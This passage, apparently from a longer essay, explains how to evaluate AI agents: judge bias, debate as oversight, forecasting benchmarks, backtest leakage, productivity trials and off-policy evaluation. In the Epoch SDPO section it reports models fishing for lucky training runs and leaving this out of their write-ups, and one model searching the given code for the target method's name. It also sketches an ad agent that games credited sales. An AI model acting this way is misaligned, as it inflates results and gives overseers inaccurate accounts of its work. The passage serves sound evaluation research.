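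Letting models grade their own work would save staff a lot of time, but a judge model may favour its own output. This preference is a bias only if the output isn't actually better, so someone else has to assess its quality before the bias can be identified. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. Using a judge from another company may not be enough, since a judge can also favour models that learned from its outputs.

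### Choosing between research proposals

Epoch's staff could compare a chart with one that a colleague had made. Research proposals are harder to grade because nobody has yet carried them out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher will prefer. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
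2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each one.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart.

That researcher's preference is the correct answer. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared this preference with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time.

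With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would typically score within about five points of 50%. If 19 such models took the test independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result could be luck. Some evidence suggests it wasn't, although it all comes from the same 92 pairs. Fable 5 scored 48% when it spent little effort on reasoning and 60% when it spent the most, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

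Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test. Examples of earlier human preferences helped some models, but for a doubtful reason, since they often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked.

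The human scores also have weaknesses. The first round allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* summary on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used longer assessments. It reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Those reviewers had the finished papers, so they knew much more than someone who has only a plan, but their scores are still opinions.

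### Critiques and debate

A judge may recognize an error when somebody points it out, even if they would have missed it on their own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write critiques of computer code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model did alone.

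False alarms limit how much a critic can help. Suppose a critic reduces the share of bad reports that the judge passes from 30% to 10%, but its false alarms also reduce the share of good reports that the judge passes from 90% to 75%. If half the reports are good, the judge's overall error rate falls only from 20% to 17.5%.

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The method depends on a false answer being harder to defend than a true one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

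The judges in this experiment lacked information that the debaters could quote, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than when they listened to a single model argue for one answer, right or wrong. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had read something the judges had not, but otherwise the results were mixed.

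In a debate about the Canadian plan, one side could quote the customs schedule to expose a wrong tariff, or a rival's website to show that the agent had overlooked that rival, but neither side could quote next year's sales. The researchers could tell that debate had helped in their experiments because they used questions with known answers. Where no answer exists, a debate may make the judge more confident without making the verdict more accurate.

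The TASTE researchers' discussions are a human version of the same idea, and their effect was mixed. Across all judgements, agreement with researchers from outside the discussion fell from 53% before it to 49% afterward. Among judgements held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these shares come from only 76 and 65 comparisons. Discussion may have helped researchers recognize which of their opinions were well founded, without improving the others much.

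### What agreement between experts proves

The rate at which experts agree limits how accurate they can be on average. When two researchers prefer different proposals, exactly one of them is right, so if they agree on a share a of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + a)/2. Before the discussions, the TASTE researchers agreed on 53% of the pairs, so their average accuracy then was at most about 77%.

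The floor is much lower. When the two agree, both may be wrong, so their average accuracy could be as low as (1 − a)/2. For the 77% agreement on the final test, the range is 11.5% to 88.5%. If each researcher is right with probability q and their errors are independent, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

and q is about 0.87. But suppose that both of them like proposals with fashionable methods, and that fashion has nothing to do with success. They could still agree 77% of the time while being right on half the pairs. A model that matched their choices perfectly would have learned which methods are in fashion. The employer whose managers reward confident speech has the same problem with its hiring score.

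One alternative is to compare an agent's work with what researchers in the field did next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. A grader who is easily impressed by good writing would therefore miss most of the difference.

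The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign that they were weak rather than overlooked. That is plausible, but reviewers may undervalue an overlooked idea for the same reason their field did not pursue it. Nobody carried out the AI proposals to see which worked.

Agreement among experts deserves more weight when they have been able to learn from their mistakes. A banker who misses a broken formula usually hears about it when a colleague opens the spreadsheet, but researchers seldom find out that they turned down the better of two proposals, because nobody runs the rejected study.

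A firm can make better use of its experts by asking them narrower questions about the Canadian plan. If two experts disagree about whether the plan states the right tariff, they can look up the tariff. If they forecast whether a competitor will cut its prices by March, the firm can check the forecast in April. But if the firm asks whether Canada was the best choice of country, it will have only the experts' opinions.

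## Testing AI agents whose results come late

An AI agent's forecasts, such as whether a competitor will cut its prices by March, are the easiest late results to test, because each can eventually be checked against what happened, without an expert judging the agent's reasoning. But telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes hundreds of questions, and the questions a firm cares about most may take years to resolve.

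### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a price cut at 70%. Its Brier score, the squared error already used to compare the coma models, is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the competitor cuts its prices and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better.

Exaggerating doesn't pay. If the true chance is q, the agent's average score is

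(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25. The second term depends only on the question. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability scores 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so two forecasters should answer the same questions.

An average score can rank the wrong forecaster first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are toss-ups and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly and guesses on the toss-ups scores 0.125 (lower is better). Another, who knows only how often rare events occur but does somewhat better on the toss-ups, scores about 0.10. A firm that mainly fears rare disasters should prefer the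 first, although the second has the better score.

### Why it takes 900 questions

Suppose agents A and B answer the same questions and A's score is better by 0.01 on average. On individual questions the gap varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 900

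Even with 900 questions, the measured gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would require about 1,800 questions.

A gap of 0.01 between two agents' scores is worth detecting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the score of a leading model improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. At that rate, 0.01 is roughly eight months of progress. A firm that asks 20 questions a month, each taking six months to resolve, would need more than four years to collect 900 results, and by then it would have replaced both agents.

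Questions are also seldom independent. If they come in groups of ten on the same subject, and the gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the firm needs about 3,300 questions instead of 900. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can exploit such links. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American presidential election. A forecaster who picked a winner and answered everything else accordingly had about an even chance of an excellent score. The top model in a contest with many entrants may have made a lucky bet of this kind. Testing the models again from a different starting date would reveal most of these lucky bets.

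### AI systems against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gets results sooner by asking many questions with short horizons. Some concern numbers in public databases, such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The benchmark waits 50 days before ranking a new model because the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) estimates that a reliable score takes about that long.

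ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. The test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a small human lead over those systems more plausible.

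The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those given to new models, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It also notes that models can copy the market. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, its answers had a 0.994 correlation with them. Copying is a sensible way to forecast, but it won't help a firm whose question has no market.

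The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament that avoids both problems. Professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus found that the team of the ten best AI systems scored 1.25 points below the professionals on 99 shared questions, using its own scale, where zero is a tie. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

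The two tests have different weaknesses, but in both, the best AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people. Most questions in both tests resolve within months, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2035.

### Testing on the past

Backtesting avoids the wait by having a model forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. For example, a researcher in 2026 can ask a model to forecast events of 2025 and check the answers the same day. The test works only if the model has no access to the outcomes.

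Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the result to leak into a test, including through the choice of questions. For example, somebody might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. A model that has the test date, 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because the tester could already have an answer only if she had died. For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, needed no forecasting. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

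Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and the search engine ranked old pages using later data about which ones mattered.

The model's own memory is the hardest to control. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but it is only approximate. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. After the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the right date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in the middle of that month, although it may have guessed the date from earlier press reports.

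A common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the tester suspects that it memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, similarly compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, but used only events after the models' cutoffs, which the models could not have memorized. Four of the five still failed this check, with gaps of up to 0.061. Models have more recent information about events that fall soon after their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events even when nothing has leaked.

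Even a faint memory of an outcome can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from skill, however many there are, so a tester needs outside information. One option is an exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of results should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there suggests leakage. Another option is a second model that can't have seen the results but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. Both methods worked on models in which the researchers had planted leaks. At the cutoffs they tested,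 Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five leading models that the usual comparison would have flagged as suspect.

### A discovery that the models had not seen

It can take years to learn whether a research idea is valuable, but a backtest can test whether an agent would have found something that people have since discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a backtest by Epoch AI in which the discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch measured the new method's improvement as a share of SDPO's.

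Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Much of that seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

A reader who graded Fable 5 and Sol on their write-ups alone would have overrated both methods. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its true level on average. Both models' records show that they recognized that chance could inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

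The test is useful only for a short time. Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it built its method on a partial copy of SDPO and even searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Neither the newer models nor Fable 5 when given the paper matched the original result, so implementing the idea was also difficult.

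Epoch compared the agents with one published success. Many human researchers with the same computing time would also have found nothing, and researchers rarely publish such failures. The result therefore shows that the agents' work fell well short of a good project, but gives little idea of how it compares with a typical one.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Testers can find some errors in an agent's forecasts before the outcome is known. If an agent gives a 60% chance that a competitor will cut its prices and a 50% chance that it won't, the two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Someone who relied on those forecasts might spend 60 cents on a bet that pays $1 if the competitor cuts its prices and 50 cents on a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.10 and get back $1 either way.

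Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% removes the contradiction and improves them slightly. The sum of their Brier scores falls by 0.005, whether or not the competitor cuts its prices. But the true chance of a price cut might be 5%, and no consistency check could reveal that.

A forecaster that says 50% to everything passes this check, since 50% and 50% add up to 100%. Asking about three possible winners of the same contract would catch it, because its answers would add up to 150%. A slightly more careful forecaster could pass every check without any information about the competitors, by answering a third for each of three winners and a quarter for two unrelated events both happening.

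Consistency checks can still be useful for comparing existing models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), models that did better on some of the checks also tended to have better Brier scores. Both probably depend on how carefully a model reasons. The correlation would weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks, because learning to be consistent is easier than learning to predict the future.

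### Scoring answers against other answers

Economists have designed payments that reward people for honest answers even when nobody can ever check those answers. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the payment depends on how well one person's answer predicts another's.

Suppose half of an agent's reports are sound, and each reviewer reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. A reviewer who thinks a report is sound should expect a second reviewer to agree with a probability of

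0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The firm therefore treats the verdict "sound" as a forecast that the second reviewer has a 68% chance of saying "sound", and "unsound" as a forecast that this chance is 32%. It pays more for a lower Brier score. The average scores for a reviewer who thinks the report is sound are as follows.

| What the reviewers do | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.218 |
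| This reviewer lies, the other is honest | 0.347 |
| Both call every report sound | 0.102 |

A reviewer earns more by being honest than by lying if the other reviewer is honest. But both earn the most if they approve everything without reading it. Later versions of the method make this less attractive by comparing answers across many reports. Even then, the firm can't tell whether the reviewers are judging the research or something easier to see that they both respond to, such as a confident summary. The firm also has to know how often reports are sound and how reliable reviewers are, which is close to what it wanted to find out.

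The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require that knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score well. People receive a separate reward for accurate predictions.

Prelec and colleagues later used a similar idea to look for the truth, with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted on average that 80% would. "No" then gets 35% instead of the expected 20%, and earns

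ln(0.35 / 0.20) ≈ 0.56

while "yes" earns about −0.21. "No" is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The people who knew this also knew that many others would get it wrong.

The truth serum assumes a large group of people who start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. If those conditions hold, it rewards sincere answers, which may still be wrong. For example, the minority of researchers who dislike a fashionable method could be larger than people expected without knowing anything that the majority doesn't. A group of AI judges may also be smaller than it looks, because a hundred copies of one model share the same training and their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than a single answer.

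### When the plan changes the result

A good record on ordinary forecasts is some evidence that an agent understands the world its plans depend on. But the firm considering Canada wants to know what would happen if it went there, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best people.

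Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the firm's profits rise in 75% of strong economies and 25% of weak ones, whether or not it enters Canada. Suppose also that the directors approve expansions mostly in good times, so the economy is strong in 90% of the cases where the firm enters and 30% of those where it doesn't. The correct forecast is then a 70% chance of higher profits if the firm enters and 40% if it stays out, even though entering makes no difference. To isolate the effect of entering, the agent would have to compare entering with staying out in the same economy, but the firm can observe only one of them.

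The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what effect the decision had, then score an agent's forecast of that effect. But a game has fixed rules, and a model that understands them may still misjudge Canadian customers.

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts about a plan it also chooses would teach it to recommend predictable plans. If the firm stays out of Canada, the agent can forecast with certainty that there will be no Canadian sales and get a perfect Brier score of 0. If the firm enters with a 50% chance of success, the agent's best forecast scores 0.25 on average, even if entering is the better choice. The firm can avoid this problem by scoring forecasts only on events that its decision doesn't affect, such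 as next year's tariff. The competitor's prices may not qualify, since the competitor might cut them in response to the firm's entry.

An AI agent's judgement is easier to test in research than in strategy when experiments are cheap. Before a laboratory compares two training methods, the agent can predict which will score higher. The laboratory can then run both, including the one it would otherwise have dropped. After a few hundred such comparisons, the laboratory would know fairly well how far to trust the agent's judgement on small experiments. That record might not carry over to a five-year project or a fast-changing field. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

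## Measuring what an AI agent changed after deployment

Once a firm has deployed an AI agent, it can ask what would be different without it, which is a more practical question than how good the agent's judgement is. The agent's score on test tasks, such as the share of software bugs it fixes, is a poor guide to the answer, because the work may not be good enough to use or may pile up waiting for the next person who has to handle it.

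### More code, but little more software

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, counts a problem as solved if the agent's code passes automatic tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, so they might have done much better with a reviewer's comments.

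Even code that passes review may not lead to more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The firm completed only slightly more work items, an increase that chance could explain, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so human reviewers had apparently become the bottleneck.

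Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. That would be a very large gain, but it shows that a count of code can be a poor measure of productivity.

### An agent that spends $10,000 on ads

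Advertisers have begun to let agents run whole campaigns. Yahoo and the advertising technology company PubMatic both launched such agents in January 2026, according to PPC Land. PPC Land also warns that advertisers on opaque platforms can't tell whether the ads caused the reported gains in sales.

An agent with a $10,000 budget could either retarget people who have already visited the shop's website, at the rates from the earlier retargeting example, or look for new customers.

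| Choice | Reported sales per dollar | Caused sales per dollar | Total reported | Total caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting | $10 | $0.50 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| New customers | $2 | $1.50 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

An agent told to maximize reported sales chooses retargeting, which is credited with five times as many sales as the alternative but causes a third as many. A more capable agent would not fix this, because it would only find the retargeting audience sooner.

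The shop might mistake the agent for a great success. If its marketing manager used to split the budget evenly, the ads were credited with $60,000 in sales but caused only $10,000. After the agent takes over, reported sales rise by 67%, to about $100,000, while the sales caused by the ads fall by half, to $5,000. If the shop paid the agent's seller 5% of reported sales, the seller would earn an extra $2,000 from this change.

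The shop could instead tell the agent to maximize the sales that the ads cause, but it would need experiments to estimate those sales and would also have to consider its costs. At a gross margin of 50%, the ads to new customers earn $7,500 in gross profit for every $10,000 spent, so an agent told to maximize immediate profit would spend none of the budget.

To measure what the agent itself changed, the shop could let it control the budget in some randomly chosen regions and leave the manager in charge in the others. The shop should then compare total sales in the two groups of regions, including sales not credited to any ad. The true difference is only $5,000, which the shop could easily fail to detect in a single campaign.

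### The 2025 experiment with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized experiment on real software work with 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
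2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. The developers did the work, usually recorded their screens and reported their hours.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

The developers had to define the tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate a count of output. A developer using AI may write longer code or split one job into three, and so seem more productive without getting more done.

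The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
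| Developers' estimate afterward | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes. The researchers estimated a 19% slowdown after adjusting for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A simple comparison of averages would have given a 34% slowdown.

The developers were reasonably good at judging their work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task because each developer did each task only once. Some of them also found the work less effortful with AI, and may have thought they were working faster because it felt easier.

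The 19% slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their large, complicated projects very well. These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI agents have improved far too much since then for the 19% figure to describe their effect today. The study is still a good reason to distrust surveys, since the developers' impression differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points.

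### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

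The researchers regard these figures as unreliable, mainly because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline.

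Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 18 hours each and the other two to two hours each, so the total falls from 200 hours to 148, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the last two tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%. Random assignment still makes a fair comparison among the tasks she submitted, but those are the tasks where AI helps least.

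A different problem arises when developers drop tasks after the coin flip. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks take less time on average, and the study underestimates how much AI helps. Working time had also become harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

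One way around the refusals is to give every participant AI. In a pilot published in November 2026, METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had them spend eight hours making a model-training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4). Because the pilot compared two models on one task with a measurable result, it does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, or how much it helps with the rest of a researcher's work.

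METR has also explored whether it could use 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with a coding agent to set an upper limit on productivity gains. This kind of study doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it depends on an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without it.

For a whole company, there may be no comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times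 the earlier pace.

The team could rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but it couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of the company that worked without AI. Its 80% figure therefore depends on judgement about what else had changed. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Three ways to keep a comparison group

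A firm that plans the comparison before it deploys an agent can do better. The cheapest opportunity is often a staggered rollout, in which teams get the agent at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Imagine that teams with the agent go from 200 solved requests a week to 230, while the waiting teams go from 190 to 210. The estimated effect is

(230 − 200) − (210 − 190) = 10 requests a week

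and not the 30 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the firm draws the order of the teams by lot, chance alone can break that assumption. Chen and Stratton had to argue for it, because their firms chose when to adopt, and a firm that expects to grow may buy new tools early.

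With randomized access, the firm chooses by lot who gets the agent for a fixed period. It can randomize by team, person or request. Smaller units give more cases and a more precise estimate, but employees can bias that estimate by avoiding the condition they dislike, as METR found. Randomizing customer requests reduces this risk, since customers don't usually know which condition they are in.

A permanent holdout is a small group that goes without the agent indefinitely. It is the only one of these designs that can still show an effect after two years, when the agent may have changed how people work or which skills they have kept.

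To compare the costs, take a firm with 40 support teams and an agent that is worth $5,000 a month to each.

| Design | Team-months without the agent | Cost if the agent works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout, five more teams each month | 140 | $700,000 | The comparison ends when the last team gets the agent |
| Randomized access, 20 teams wait three months | 60 | $300,000 | Shows only short-term effects |
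| Permanent holdout of two teams | 24 a year | $120,000 a year | Two teams are too few for a precise estimate |

Most firms can't train 40 teams in one month. If the firm would have taken eight months anyway, drawing the order of the teams by lot costs almost nothing extra, even though the staggered rollout looks the most expensive option. For this reason, an expert interviewed in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls such phased launches an underused opportunity. The holdout also requires the firm to maintain its old software and procedures for two teams, a cost the table leaves out.

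Trials that need specially recruited participants cost more. METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) puts the cost of one randomized trial of AI in biology at $1.9 million. Most of that was fixed, so testing a second model on the same participants would have added little to the total.

### Reusing logged decisions

Firms replace agents too often to run a new experiment for each one. Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old agent to estimate how a new one would have performed. It works only if the old agent chose its actions partly at random and the firm recorded the probability of each choice.

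Consider an agent that handles complaints. In each case it offers a refund with a probability of 20% and a replacement with a probability of 80%. The firm wants to know how many customers order again. Its logs contain 1,000 complaints:

| Action | Complaints | Customers who ordered again |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Replacement | 800 | 320 (40%) |

A new agent would offer refunds 60% of the time and replacements 40% of the time. Each logged refund should therefore count three times (0.6 / 0.2) and each replacement half (0.4 / 0.8). The estimated share of customers who would order again is

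(120 × 3 + 320 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.52

compared with 0.44 under the old agent. The general formula, called inverse propensity weighting, is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where xᵢ is the situation in case i, aᵢ the action the old agent took, rᵢ the result, and π the probability with which each agent would take that action in that situation. The weights turn the old agent's mix of actions into the new one's, so the average is right in the long run.

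This works only if the old agent sometimes took every action that the new one might take. Say the new agent would phone the customer in half of all cases, offer a refund in 30% and a replacement in 20%, and the old agent never phoned anyone. The logs contain no phone calls to reweight, so the formula gives

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.26

as if every customer who got a call had left. If 80% of them would in fact order again, the true figure is 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.66. The new agent looks much worse than the old one and is much better. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error always equals the expected result of the untried actions, so a million more logged complaints would not reduce it. The firm is in the position of a lender that never accepted a risky applicant, and like the lender it can learn more only by trying the action on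 a random few.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle untried actions. The firm can forbid them, estimate their results from similar cases, or consider only new agents that rarely take them. The third worked particularly well in their tests, but it would rule out the agent that phones.

Actions that the old agent tried very rarely also make the estimate unreliable. If it had phoned one customer in 1,000, each call would count 500 times, and the estimate would depend on what one or two people did. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items and a new system that would choose among the best ten. When the old system had picked at random from ten items that looked promising, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of random choices from the whole catalogue. A firm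 that knows roughly what its next agent will do can therefore lose less by randomizing if it mostly chooses actions that seem good. If it knows nothing about the next agent or the likely results, spreading the choices evenly protects it best against a very bad estimate.

The method suits agents that choose from a few options. The weights multiply across the steps of a task, so if the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged steps, that run counts as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. If the task is to write a strategy memo, the two agents would almost never write the same text, so the logs would be useless.

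Reweighting also can't fix a bad measure of success. If the ad agent's logs contain only the sales credited to ads, the firm can estimate only credited sales for a new agent. To estimate the sales the ads caused, it would have to record every purchase and have the old agent withhold ads from some people at random.

### Objections to testing agents at work

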